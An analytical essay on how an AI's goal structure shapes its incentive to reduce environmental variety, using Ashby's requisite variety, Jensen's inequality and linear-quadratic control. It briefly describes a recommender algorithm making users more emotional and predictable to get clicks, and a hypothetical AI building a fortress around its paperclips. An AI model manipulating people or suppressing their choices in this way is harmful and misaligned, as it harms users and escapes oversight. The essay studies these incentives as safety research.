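# How the incentive to reduce environmental variety depends on an AI's goal structure

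## Regulation, variety and the two answers in dispute

Regulation means keeping something within acceptable limits despite disturbances. Thermostats, autopilots and living bodies all do this. Broadly, a regulator can either respond to each disturbance as it comes or reduce the kinds of disturbance that occur. For example, a warehouse robot could learn to grip parcels of every shape, or the warehouse could require one size of box and use a much simpler robot.

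The choice between these courses matters for artificial intelligence because an AI system that does better in a less varied world has a reason to make the world less varied, and much of the world's variety consists of people and their choices. How strong that reason is depends on the system's goal. On one view, almost any goal gives an agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) some reason to simplify its surroundings. On the opposing view, only some goals do, and the incentive seems general because of an assumption about controllers' goals. The dispute is easiest to follow from a 1950s theory of regulation.

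### Regulation and its terms

The theory belongs to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) uses a thermostatically controlled water bath as a simple case. The water has to stay between 36 and 37°C, but a cold flask lowered into it, a draught or sunlight could push the temperature out of that range. The thermostat responds only after one of these disturbances has begun to warm or cool the water.

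Ashby's test for choosing between two temperature-controlled baths is to expose both to similar disturbances for a day and compare the temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record shows nothing about that day's disturbances, because a good regulator keeps variety in the disturbances from reaching the variable it is meant to control.

Regulators can fall short in several ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a heater too weak for a blizzard and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. The paper also distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do. If someone has set a powerful heater never to run at full power, the unused power doesn't help regulate the temperature.

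In Ashby's vocabulary, a *disturbance* is a change that the agent did not choose and that may affect what it cares about. A *response* is what the regulator does about it, and the *outcome* is what the two produce together. *Variety* is the number of distinguishable states that something can take, or the logarithm of that number. This number depends on the observer. *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?* (Schwaninger and Ott, 2023) gives the example of a light bulb, which has two states for someone reading a book (on and off) but at least three for an electrician, who also cares whether a dark bulb is broken.

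### The law of requisite variety

Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, representing the disturbance, picks a row. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, which represents a response. The cell where they meet is the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

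If the regulator needs outcome *a*, it plays β against 1, α against 2 and γ against 3, and gets *a* every time. It could force *b* or *c* just as easily. If it loses any one column, it can no longer guarantee the same outcome every time.

The law of requisite variety generalizes this. It rests on an assumption that the table satisfies: no column contains the same outcome twice, so a response held fixed sends different disturbances to different outcomes. A given outcome can then appear at most once per column, which means that it can cover at most as many disturbances as there are responses. It follows that

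$$\text{number of outcomes} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}$$

or, with each variety measured as a logarithm,

$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \;\geq\; V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{responses}}.$$

With 8 disturbances and 2 responses, at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes must remain, or 3 − 1 = 2 bits in base-2 logarithms. In one example that reaches this minimum, disturbances and outcomes are both numbered 1 to 8, and response A turns each disturbance into the outcome with the same number. Response B swaps neighbours, so disturbance 1 gives outcome 2 and disturbance 2 gives outcome 1, disturbance 3 gives outcome 4 and disturbance 4 gives outcome 3, and so on. A regulator that answers odd-numbered disturbances with A and even-numbered ones with B leaves only outcomes 1, 3, 5 and 7.

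To bring the floor down to a single outcome, either the responses must multiply or the disturbances must thin out, or some of each:

| Disturbances | Responses | Fewest possible outcomes | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Halving the number of disturbances lowers the floor by one bit, as doubling the number of responses does. But the floor is only a minimum, and whether the responses can reach it also depends on which disturbances remain. If disturbances 1 and 2 remain, responses A and B can bring both to outcome 1. If 1 and 3 remain, the responses cannot bring both to the same outcome, because disturbance 1 leads only to outcomes 1 and 2, and disturbance 3 only to outcomes 3 and 4.

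Ashby stated the law for the case where the variety of the disturbances is "given and fixed". In that case only more variety in the responses can help, hence the slogan in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that "only variety can destroy variety". But the inequality does not require the disturbances to stay fixed. An agent that can change its environment can either increase the variety of its responses or reduce the variety of the disturbances, and the law does not determine which takes fewer resources or which the agent would prefer.

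The floor depends on the assumption about columns. Ashby also worked out the case where each outcome appears *k* times in a column, so that the environment merges some disturbances by itself. The floor then drops by a further log *k*. With 8 disturbances, 2 responses and *k* = 2, it is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 bit, or two outcomes. A tortoise's shell similarly turns many different blows and bites into the same negligible jolt inside. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) treats how disturbances are counted as the key assumption that any real application of the law must satisfy. If one burst of heat corrects both a cold flask and a draught, the two are hardly separate disturbances for the water bath.

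A plain count also leaves out how often each state occurs. Ashby therefore proved a matching bound for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that accounts for each state's probability. Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits. If one of them happens 93% of the time and the other seven 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.56 bits, so a world can become much more predictable even though all the same states remain possible.

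### Changing the responses or changing the world

Most advice drawn from the law concerns the response side. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the law to AI agents built on large language models. Such an agent needs enough distinct actions to deal with its environment and enough distinct internal states to tell situations apart, and whichever is smaller sets the limit. The remedies they discuss improve the agent by giving it tools it can combine flexibly, richer memory and a more expressive internal model of the world.

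Schwaninger and Ott, who write about management, describe both courses: an agent can amplify its own variety or attenuate the variety it faces. In their example, a company in a complex market can enlarge its sales force and improve its information systems, or it can divide the market into segments and serve only some of them. Segmenting shrinks the part of the market that the company has to deal with but leaves the market as varied as before. A powerful enough company might go further and make its customers more alike.

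Ashby came close to this second course when he discussed regulators too weak for their surroundings. Such a regulator might lower its standards, increase its capacity, or discover that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to, because some of them always occur together or follow a pattern. Ashby called such a pattern a constraint, and he thought finding one was the only hope when the other remedies fail. An agent that reduces variety changes the world to create a constraint, whereas Ashby's regulator discovers one that already exists.

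More variety can sometimes help a regulator. Ashby asked why higher animals have sensitive skins and a playful curiosity that bring in more variety than they immediately need, when avoiding it might seem safer. He explained that variety arriving as information helps the animal block the variety that would harm it, so an animal that can use such information should take in as much as it can. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) adds, from the study of organizations, that an environment sometimes has too little variety, and a controller should then try to increase it.

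### Goals and expected utility

Ashby's theory takes the goal as given. Chin and colleagues define a goal as a desired state of the world, or a set of such states, which matches Ashby's division of outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. This division is adequate for a water bath but too coarse for an agent that prefers some acceptable outcomes to others.

A *utility function* is finer. It assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. Since an agent rarely knows exactly what its action will lead to, decision theory has it compare actions by *expected utility*, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

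$$EU(\text{action}) = \sum_{\text{outcomes}} P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) \times U(\text{outcome}).$$

An action with an even chance of utility 2 or utility 8 has an expected utility of 5. A goal in Ashby's sense is the special case where every acceptable outcome has utility 1 and every other outcome has utility 0, so expected utility equals the probability of success.

Five kinds of goal matter for the dispute. An agent with a set-point goal tries to keep a quantity at or near a given value, as the water bath does. An agent that avoids surprise prefers observations that its own model of the world gave a high probability. An open-ended maximizer always prefers more of something. A satisficer accepts any option or result above a threshold. A bounded goal has a limit of amount, time or scope, beyond which more adds nothing.

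### The two answers

The first answer is that reducing variety serves nearly every goal. In a simpler world, an agent needs fewer sensors, fewer prepared responses and less computation, and it can better predict the results of its actions. These advantages apply whatever the agent's goal is. If so, a simpler world would be among the means that agents with very different final goals would all pursue, along with money and spare capacity, as Sotala proposed in *Simplifying the environment*. The thesis that such shared means exist is known as instrumental convergence.

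The second answer is that the benefit only seems general because the standard picture of a controller assumes that its goal is a fixed outcome. For such a controller, variety in the outcome is failure by definition, and variety in the world is a threat. Ashby openly simplified by treating every target as if it had the form "keep the outcome constant at *a*", which he found very convenient. He showed that this form can cover even moving targets. A searchlight that follows an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles, but it keeps the angle between beam and aircraft at zero. An open-ended maximizer is harder to fit into this form because a higher outcome is always better for it, so no value *a* can serve as its target.

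The table with 8 disturbances and 2 responses can illustrate both positions. Suppose the disturbances are equally likely and something removes all but one neighbouring pair, such as 1 and 2 or 7 and 8. An agent that wants the same outcome every time, no matter which, goes from four outcomes to one, so it benefits regardless of which pair remains.

Another agent's utility is the number of the outcome. Before the change, it could see each disturbance and choose the better response, so it got 2, 4, 6 or 8 with equal probability, for an expected utility of 5. After the change, it always gets 8 if disturbances 7 and 8 remain, but only 2 if 1 and 2 remain. Its average utility over the four possible pairs is still 5. This agent therefore has a strong interest in which disturbances remain, but no interest in simply reducing their number.

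That calculation assumes the agent sees every disturbance before it acts. If it can't see them, it can do no better than always use one response, for an expected utility of 4.5. If the world then shrinks to a single disturbance, and the agent knows which one, it can choose the better response without looking. Its expected utility, averaged over the eight disturbances that could remain, is 5. The extra half unit comes entirely from the world becoming predictable, and the agent gains it even though it has no preference for sameness. The first answer relies on gains of this sort. A defender of the second can reply that letting the agent see the disturbances would have gained the same half unit without changing the world.

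## How to measure what an agent gains from less variety

In the table of eight disturbances, an agent that saw each disturbance before acting gained nothing on average from facing fewer of them, while an agent that acted without seeing it gained half a unit. To measure such gains more generally, let θ be a number that describes the environment, such as a temperature, a price or the number of parcels that arrive in a day. Let V(θ) be the utility the agent gets from its best available response to θ.

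The agent's incentive to reduce variety is the difference that a less variable environment would make to the average of V, before any costs:

$$\text{incentive} = E_{\text{after}}[V(\theta)] - E_{\text{before}}[V(\theta)].$$

If the change removes all variation but leaves the mean alone, θ always equals E[θ], and the incentive becomes

$$V(E[\theta]) - E[V(\theta)].$$

The mean has to stay fixed because otherwise the measure mixes the incentive to reduce variation with the incentive to change the mean. Suppose V(θ) = θ and an action halves the variation but also raises the mean from 10 to 11. The agent gains 1, all of it from the higher mean. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a broader notion, *value of control*, which a variable has if the agent could do better by deciding how that variable behaves. θ has value of control for this agent because the agent would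 set θ as high as possible, but the agent gains nothing from less variation around the same mean.

### Jensen's inequality

Whether an agent gains from less variation in θ depends on how V curves. If V is *concave*, each further unit of θ adds less than the one before. A one-unit swing in the bad direction then lowers V more than an equal swing in the good direction raises it, so the average of V is below V at the average θ, and the agent gains from less variation. If V is *convex*, each further unit adds more than the one before, and the agent loses from less variation. If V is a straight line, the swings cancel and variation makes no difference. This result is known as Jensen's inequality.

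*Performance in a variable world* (Denny, 2019) shows how variation can change an average, using a hypothetical animal whose body temperature is 21°C at night and 31°C by day. At a steady 26°C, its metabolic rate would be 4.8 watts per kilogram. Alternating between 21 and 31°C gives a lower average rate because the curve of metabolic rate against temperature bends downward in that region, and swinging between 16 and 36°C lowers the average further. Near the coldest temperature the animal can survive, the curve bends upward, so variation raises the average.

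A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Write μ for the mean of θ and σ for its standard deviation, a measure of how far θ typically strays from the mean. Close to μ,

$$V(\theta) \approx V(\mu) + V'(\mu)(\theta-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}V''(\mu)(\theta-\mu)^2,$$

where V′ is the slope of V and V″ its curvature, negative for a concave V and positive for a convex one. In the average over θ, the deviations above and below the mean cancel, so the middle term vanishes. The average squared deviation is the variance, σ². Therefore

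$$V(\mu) - E[V(\theta)] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}V''(\mu)\,\sigma^2.$$

Mathematicians call this difference, with its sign reversed, the *Jensen gap*, as in *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (2026).

### The running example

From here on, θ follows a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 4, so about 95% of its values lie between 2 and 18. The agent can cut the standard deviation to 2 without changing the mean, which would narrow that range to 6–14. The variance would fall from 16 to 4, so the incentive is about −½V″ × 12, or −6V″. Removing all the variation would be worth −8V″.

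| Shape of V | V″ | Gain from cutting σ to 2 | Gain from removing all variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | −0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convex | 0.5 | −3 | −4 |

The states of a continuous quantity can't be counted, so we use the standard deviation to measure variety here. Halving the standard deviation of a normal distribution lowers its entropy by exactly one bit, just as halving the number of equally likely disturbances does.

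The sign of a gain means the same for every agent, but its size does not, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 would multiply the gain by 100 without changing any of the agent's choices. Comparing sizes between agents therefore requires a common unit, such as the fall in the mean of θ that each would accept in exchange for the cut in variety.

### Where the formula needs care

The approximation is exact when V is quadratic, because its curvature is the same everywhere. For other functions, *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* (Liao and Berg, 2017) proves that the true gap lies between half the variance times the smallest curvature and half the variance times the largest. These limits can be far apart. In one of the paper's examples, with an exponential function and a skewed distribution, the true gap is about 0.351, but the curvature at the mean gives 0.206. The approximation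 is even worse for goals with a threshold. V is flat on both sides of the threshold, so its curvature at the mean is zero even though variation determines how often the agent falls short. For such goals one has to average V directly.

The sign of the incentive can also change under a single goal. In a model of a parasite that infects water fleas, *Short-term temperature fluctuations increase disease in a Daphnia-parasite infectious disease system* found that temperature variation affected the prevalence of infection differently along different parts of the same curve. Similarly, an agent whose V bends upward at low θ and downward at high θ could lose from less variety in a poor environment and gain from it in a good one.

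Variance can also be a misleading measure of variability. Suppose θ is 6 or 14 with equal probability in one environment, and in another it is 0 with probability 1/10 and about 11.1 otherwise. Both have mean 10, and the second has the lower variance (about 11, against 16). Yet an agent that needs 4 and has no use for more does better in the first, which never leaves it short. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) instead call one distribution more variable than another if it has the same distribution as the other plus noise that averages zero whatever the starting value. They prove that this holds exactly when every agent with a concave utility function prefers the less variable one. In the running example, a normal distribution with standard deviation 4 is one with standard deviation 2 plus independent noise of variance 12, so every agent with a concave V gains when the standard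 deviation is cut from 4 to 2.

The choice of θ also matters. Suppose θ is the side length of a square plot and the agent cares about area. V is then θ², which is convex, and reducing the variation in side length while keeping its mean fixed lowers the average area from 116 to 104. If the reduction instead kept the average area fixed, the agent would lose nothing. V is therefore concave or convex with respect to a particular quantity, and the formula applies to actions that don't change the mean of that quantity.

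### Acting before or after seeing θ

V describes an agent that knows θ when it acts. This knowledge can reverse the incentive to reduce variety, as the economist Walter Oi showed in 1961 for a firm that must accept the market price. Economist Writing Every Day's *Uncertainty Increases Profits?* (2026) explains that the firm produces more when the price is high and less when it is low, so its profit is convex in price, rising faster as the price increases. The firm therefore earns more on average from unstable prices than from a steady price with the same mean. Friberg and Martensen's *Variability and average profits* extends the result to variable input prices and to firms with some power over their own price.

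In the running example, let θ be the price and let producing q units cost q²/2. A firm that sees the price produces q = θ and earns θ²/2. Its average profit is 58 when the standard deviation of the price is 4, 52 when it is 2, and 50 when the price never moves. (This ignores the chance of a negative price, which is below 1%.) The firm would therefore lose 6 on average by reducing the standard deviation from 4 to 2.

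If the firm has to choose its output before it sees the price, its best choice is 10 units, which gives a profit of 10θ − 50. This averages 50 however much the price varies, because once output is fixed, profit is a straight line in the price and only the mean price matters. A firm that takes the market price and knows its costs therefore can't earn more on average than it would under certainty if it chooses output first, though Economist Writing Every Day suggests it might. A firm that sees the price first can choose the output whose profit line is highest at that price. The maximum of these lines curves upward, so the firm's average profit is higher when the price varies around the same mean.

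More generally, let U(a, θ) be the utility of action a in state θ. For an agent that must act before seeing θ, the gain from removing all variation splits into two parts:

$$V(\mu) - \max_a E[U(a,\theta)] = \big(V(\mu) - E[V(\theta)]\big) + \big(E[V(\theta)] - \max_a E[U(a,\theta)]\big).$$

The first bracket is what an agent that sees θ would gain from a perfectly steady world. The second is the value of seeing θ, which is never negative because an agent can always ignore what it sees. An agent that acts without seeing θ therefore gains at least as much from a perfectly steady world as one that sees θ. For the firm, the first bracket is −8 and the second is +8.

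The goal matters as much as the timing. If the firm's owner values profit by its square root, the owner's V is proportional to θ rather than θ², so the owner is indifferent to steadier prices even though they lower average profit. If the owner disliked uneven profits more strongly, V would be concave and the owner would have an incentive to steady prices.

### Predictable and uniform

*Homogenization*, which makes the parts of the world more alike, is different from making the world more predictable. A botanical garden may contain thousands of species, but a gardener with the planting plan knows what grows in every bed. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby traced prediction to patterns he called constraints. For example, anti-aircraft gunners can predict where an aircraft will be because it can't jump from one point in the sky to another, even though it can still go almost anywhere.

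A pure gas is a harder case. Its molecules are all alike, yet no one can predict the path of any of them for long. Its pressure, however, hardly changes in a sealed container at a constant temperature. Whether the gas is predictable for an agent depends on whether the molecules' paths or the pressure affects the agent's results.

Making the parts of something more alike can make the whole less predictable. Suppose an agent depends on the average of four quantities, each with mean 10 and standard deviation 4. If they vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 2, because highs in one tend to offset lows in another. If they always move together, the average has a standard deviation of 4. An agent with a concave V would therefore lose if making the four more alike also made them rise and fall together.

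Fish populations behave this way. *Population dynamics of Pinfish in the eastern Gulf of Mexico (1998-2016)* found that a population spread over four estuaries was 42% more stable than a single homogeneous population would have been. The benefit was 35% for the two northern estuaries together but only 5% for the two southern ones, so spreading a population over several places doesn't guarantee much stability. Fishers can gain from a similar effect. *The portfolio effect in a small-scale fishery* found that species in one estuary responded differently to changes in salinity, and that fishers who caught a mixture had steadier catches and incomes.

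An agent that seeks predictability therefore need not destroy its surroundings. *Simplifying the environment* observes that destruction can make a well-studied world harder to understand, because it replaces familiar patterns with conditions no one has examined. People often make their world easier to manage by adding structure, such as houses and insurance contracts.

### Disturbances, outcomes and options

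An agent can steady an outcome without reducing the disturbances, as Ashby's searchlight does. In another of Ashby's examples, a driver on a winding lane keeps the car at an almost constant distance from the verge. Straightening the lane would reduce the variety of the bends and of the driver's actions, but it would barely reduce the variety of the outcome, because the car's distance from the verge already varied little.

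Disturbances can be hard to separate from options. Suppose two suppliers make offers whose values vary independently, each with mean 10 and standard deviation 4. A buyer assigned to one of them at random gets 10 on average, and the variation is a disturbance. A buyer who can compare the offers and take the better one gets about 12.3 on average, because the variation now supplies options. The suppliers are the same in both cases, and only the buyer's freedom to choose differs. Cutting each standard deviation to 2 would reduce the second buyer's average to about 11.1, and making the suppliers identical would reduce it to 10. Similarly, people with different skills and opinions are harder for an agent to predict than identical people would be, but they give it more to choose from.

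### Uniformity as an end, a means or a by-product

An agent that makes the world more uniform may want uniformity for its own sake, use it as a means to something else, or produce it as a by-product. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a test that identifies by-products. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

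Suppose a company fells a mixed forest and plants a single kind of tree. If the forest were guaranteed to become uniform even when left alone, a company that wanted the timber would still fell it, so for that company uniformity is a by-product. A company whose machines can handle only one kind of tree would be just as happy to leave the forest alone, so it intends the uniformity. Agents intend both their ends and their means, so telling those apart takes a second test. If the machines were guaranteed to work equally well in a mixed forest, the company that uses them would lose its reason to fell the trees, but someone who simply likes rows of identical trees would still have one.

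Everitt and colleagues draw a similar line for AI systems. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable when influencing that variable is a way for the system to gain utility, which excludes side effects. In their example, an algorithm recommends posts to get clicks. A more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the algorithm could choose posts that stir strong emotions, making the user predictable as a means to more clicks. They propose rewarding the algorithm instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer helps it. Their method uses a diagram of causes and effects to show whether such an incentive can exist, but comparing the strength of two incentives requires a formula like the one above.

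Insurance is hard to place in these categories. *Simplifying the environment* lists it as a way of making the world simpler, since people buy insurance even when they know that it costs more than it pays out on average. A reader replied that ordinary risk aversion explains this, because each extra unit of wealth matters less than the one before, so losses hurt more than equal gains help. On this view, predictability is just a side benefit. Both explanations fit the purchase, but one could test them by telling the customer exactly what next year's losses will be, without compensating for them. Someone who wanted only to plan ahead would no longer need the policy, while a risk-averse customer would still want protection from the losses.

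### From incentive to action

An agent with a positive incentive may still leave the world as it is, because reducing variety takes effort and resources. In the concave case with V″ = −0.5, cutting the standard deviation from 4 to 3 gains 1.75 units of utility, from 3 to 2 gains 1.25, from 2 to 1 gains 0.75, and from 1 to 0 gains 0.25. If each step takes effort and resources worth 1 unit, the agent should stop at 2. Removing all the variety would leave it no better off than doing nothing. An agent that gains only because it can't see θ in time should also compare what it would take to change the world with what it would take to get a forecast.

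V leaves out some benefits of less variety. A warehouse robot that might have to handle parcels of any shape must carry equipment for all of them, even on a day when only one shape arrives. That burden depends on the whole range of possible parcels, so it doesn't appear in the result for any single θ. An agent with the convex V in the table loses 3 when the standard deviation falls to 2, but it would still gain 1 overall if needing less equipment were worth 4 to it. The view that nearly every goal favours a simpler world depends largely on benefits of this kind, whereas the opposing view depends on the shape of V.

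## Goals that hold a quantity at a fixed value

A goal of holding a quantity at a set value makes V concave almost by definition, because every deviation, up or down, counts as a loss. The usual measure of that loss is the squared error, (x − x\*)², where x is the quantity and x\* is its set value. An error of 2 counts as four times the loss of an error of 1.

Suppose x sits exactly at x\* when θ is at its mean of 10. When θ strays from the mean, the controller cancels part of the effect and leaves a fraction r. The error is then r(θ − 10), and the expected loss is

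$$E[(x-x^*)^2] = r^2\sigma^2.$$

| Fraction left, r | Loss when σ = 4 | Loss when σ = 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for r = 1/2 is the concave case from the previous section, where V″ was −0.5. The goal is the same in every row, but the gain ranges from 12 to zero. So a set-point goal determines the direction of the incentive, and its size depends on how badly the controller handles disturbances. Squaring the error affects only the size. If the loss were the distance from the set point rather than its square, the controller with r = 1/2 would still gain, because its average loss would fall from about 1.6 to 0.8.

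Halving either r or σ cuts the loss to a quarter, since both enter the formula in the same way. Ashby's law allows a similar trade between more responses and fewer disturbances. A controller that gets better at absorbing disturbances has less to gain from removing them, but whatever improved its responses may also have made it better at changing its surroundings.

### Certainty equivalence

The zero in the last row assumes that absorbing a disturbance takes no effort, but it usually does. Suppose a disturbance pushes the quantity away by d, the controller pushes back by u, and the effort adds u² to the loss. The total loss is (d − u)² + u², which is smallest when u = d/2. The best policy therefore leaves half of each disturbance uncorrected, whether σ is 4 or 2. The average total loss under this policy is σ²/2, so it falls from 8 to 2 when σ is halved. Half of that reduction comes from smaller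 errors and half from less effort. A controller with r = 0 would have no error to reduce, but its average loss from effort would still fall from 16 to 4.

This is a small case of linear-quadratic control. "Linear" means that actions and disturbances move the controlled quantity in proportion to their size, and "quadratic" means that the controller pays for squared errors and squared effort. In most such problems the controller has to act before it sees the next disturbance. Let m be the error that its action would leave if no disturbance came, and let w be the disturbance, with mean zero and variance σ². Then

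$$E[(m+w)^2] = m^2 + 2m\,E[w] + E[w^2] = m^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The action changes m but not σ², so the best action doesn't depend on σ. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) gives the same explanation for problems with many steps, where the disturbance again adds a separate term that no action affects. The controller can therefore act as if every disturbance will equal its average. This result is called certainty equivalence, and QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* credits it to Herbert Simon and Henri Theil in the 1950s.

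In QuantEcon's example, a deviation shrinks by a tenth each period if left alone, and random shocks keep adding to it. The best controller always pushes back by about 52% of the current deviation, however large the shocks are. But the shocks add about 28σ² to its total loss, where σ is the size of the shocks and each period is weighted 5% less than the one before. That is about 28 when σ is 1 and about 252 when σ is 3.

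This controller follows the same rule whatever the value of σ, so an observer could not tell from its ordinary responses how much it would gain from a lower σ. It would give up as much as 224 units to reduce σ from 3 to 1, but this incentive would show only if the controller had an action that changed σ. Certainty equivalence doesn't cover such an action, because σ² would no longer be a constant that the controller could ignore.

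Forecasts are a partial substitute. Lecture notes from Caltech label the extra term the "cost of not knowing" the disturbances, but knowing them would remove only part of it. Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control* (2009) compares four controllers on a randomly generated system with five state variables over 30 steps:

| Controller | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 442.0 |
| Fixes its whole plan at the start | 423.7 |
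| Responds to the current state at each step | 224.2 |
| Knows every disturbance in advance | 137.6 |

Some of the remaining 137.6 arises because the system starts away from its target. The rest comes from disturbances that require effort or cause errors even when the controller predicts them. The firm that could see prices before choosing its output was better off with variable prices, but a set-point controller with perfect foresight still does better when there is less to correct.

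### Absorbing, insulating and suppressing

A householder who wants a steady indoor temperature can run an air conditioner, insulate the house or, in principle, calm the weather. Air conditioning lowers r. Insulation lowers k, the fraction of the outdoor swings that gets through the walls. Calmer weather lowers σ. The expected loss is r²k²σ², so a 1% cut in any of the three lowers it by about 2%. The choice between them therefore depends on marginal cost, the price of the next small improvement, rather than on the goal itself. The householder should buy the cheapest improvement first, and a single house could never justify the cost of calming the weather.

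*Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 9* (2019) reproduces a passage in which Ashby describes the two ordinary defences against disturbances. One is to block them passively, as bark, blubber and the skull do. The other is to learn what is coming and counter it, as a fencer without armour does by parrying. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a simulated animal that uses the second defence. A bell rings before each spell of cold, and the animal learns to shiver at the bell. The shivering offsets the chill but does not make the cold spells less frequent.

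Living things also change their surroundings, mostly close by. Nests, burrows and mounds keep conditions inside them within tolerable limits, and Nile monitors lay their eggs in termite mounds to benefit from the termites' temperature control. *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection* (Clark, Deffner and colleagues, 2020) tests for this buffering using 1,045 estimates of how strongly natural selection acted on a trait in a given year. Selection varied less from year to year where it came from conditions that organisms had built or chosen. The evidence for less variation between places was weaker. Only 48 estimates involved purely constructed conditions, and those came from three species, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The findings also don't show that set-point goals are inherently local, because an animal that can build a nest has no means of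 stabilizing the climate.

A controller has more reason to act on the source of a disturbance when that source affects many of the quantities it controls, though good local protection weakens that reason. Suppose temperature swings cost each house 4 units. Insulation halves k and costs 1 unit per house, while calming the weather halves σ and costs 1,000 units in total. Either one alone saves 3 units per house. The owner of one house would insulate it. The owner of 1,200 houses would calm the weather, because insulating them all would cost 1,200 units. If those houses were already insulated, calmer weather would save only 0.75 units per house, or 900 in total, and the owner would leave the weather alone.

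### Variety that makes no difference

However poorly a thermostat regulates, it gains nothing from reducing variety that doesn't affect the temperature, such as differences in a household's wallpaper or books. People opening windows do affect the temperature, so a thermostat that could lock the windows would regulate better by doing so. The more precise the goal, the more of the world counts as a disturbance. A visitor's body heat doesn't matter in a room that must stay within 5 degrees of its target, but it does in a laboratory that must stay within a hundredth of a degree.

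Some goals build this indifference in with a tolerance band, a range around the set point within which errors cost nothing. Central banks that aim to keep inflation within a range are the standard example. Orphanides and Wieland, in *Inflation zone targeting*, study preferences of this kind, with no loss inside the zone and a squared loss outside it. Applied to the controller with r = 1/2, and measuring the loss from the edge of the band, such preferences give the following results:

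| Tolerance band | Loss when σ = 4 | Loss when σ = 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| ±2 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| ±4 | 0.05 | less than 0.001 | 0.05 |

A band of ±4 removes more than 98% of the incentive. It would remove the whole incentive if errors could never leave the band, but a few normally distributed errors always do.

The table also treats each disturbance as a separate event. When errors persist, the next shock may push a quantity near the edge of the band outside it, so a controller that looks ahead has a reason to act early. *Inflation Tolerance Bands* notes that uncertainty about shocks keeps a central bank from being entirely passive inside its zone. In the economic model of Le Bihan, Marx and Matheron (2021), a central bank that doesn't react within the band endangers stability and allows the economy to settle into more than one equilibrium. The danger is greater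 there than for a water bath, because people's expectations about the bank's behaviour influence inflation. So even when a goal tolerates any value within a band, a controller may have to act steadily inside the band to stay there.

### Several quantities at once

A living body has to hold many quantities steady together, such as temperature, water and blood sugar. This is homeostasis. Yoshida and colleagues describe a way for artificial agents to learn it. An agent's *drive* is the distance of its internal state from all its set points, and its reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces the drive. In the simplest version,

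$$\text{drive} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (h_i^* - h_i)^2},$$

where h_i is the level of quantity i and h_i\* is its set point. An agent 3 units short of water and 4 short of food has a drive of 5. Eating 4 units of food leaves a drive of 3, for a reward of 2. The same meal would earn 4 if the agent were not thirsty. Eating 8 units would overshoot by 4 and leave the drive at 5, for a reward of 0.

An agent with several set points can do worse overall by holding one quantity too tightly. Reducing one error from 1 to 0 lowers the squared loss by 1, but if that effort lets another quantity's error grow from 2 to 3, the second error adds 5. Sometimes the agent does best by letting one quantity vary so that others can recover. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which body temperature leaves its usual level while the body fights an infection.

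Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that goals of this kind would make AI systems safer. An agent with several set points can't put all its effort into one without drifting away from the others, and once all are close to target it has little left to gain. A commenter on Pihlakas's post objected that an AI could eat lunch while a single-minded helper it had created built an impenetrable fortress around its bin of paperclips. Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and replied that homeostasis was necessary but not sufficient for safety. The objection is strong because competition between goals restrains an agent only while those goals draw on the same limited resources. The fortress is also a clear example of suppressing disturbances to maintain a modest set point.

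A single quantity can behave like several when it fluctuates on different timescales. In linear systems under feedback control, reducing fluctuations at some frequencies increases them at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. The logarithm of the variance, averaged across frequencies, stays the same. If two equally wide frequency ranges each contribute a variance of 4, halving one contribution to 2 doubles the other to 8, and the total rises from 8 to 10.

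*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar effect in models of a lake, a fishery and a rangeland. In the lake model, a manager offset recent shocks in the inflow of phosphorus, a pollutant that feeds algae. Water quality varied less over periods shorter than about six years but more over longer ones, and the lake turned murky at a lower average inflow than without the smoothing. In the other two models, the fish population and the grass also collapsed under lighter fishing and grazing when managers smoothed short-term changes.

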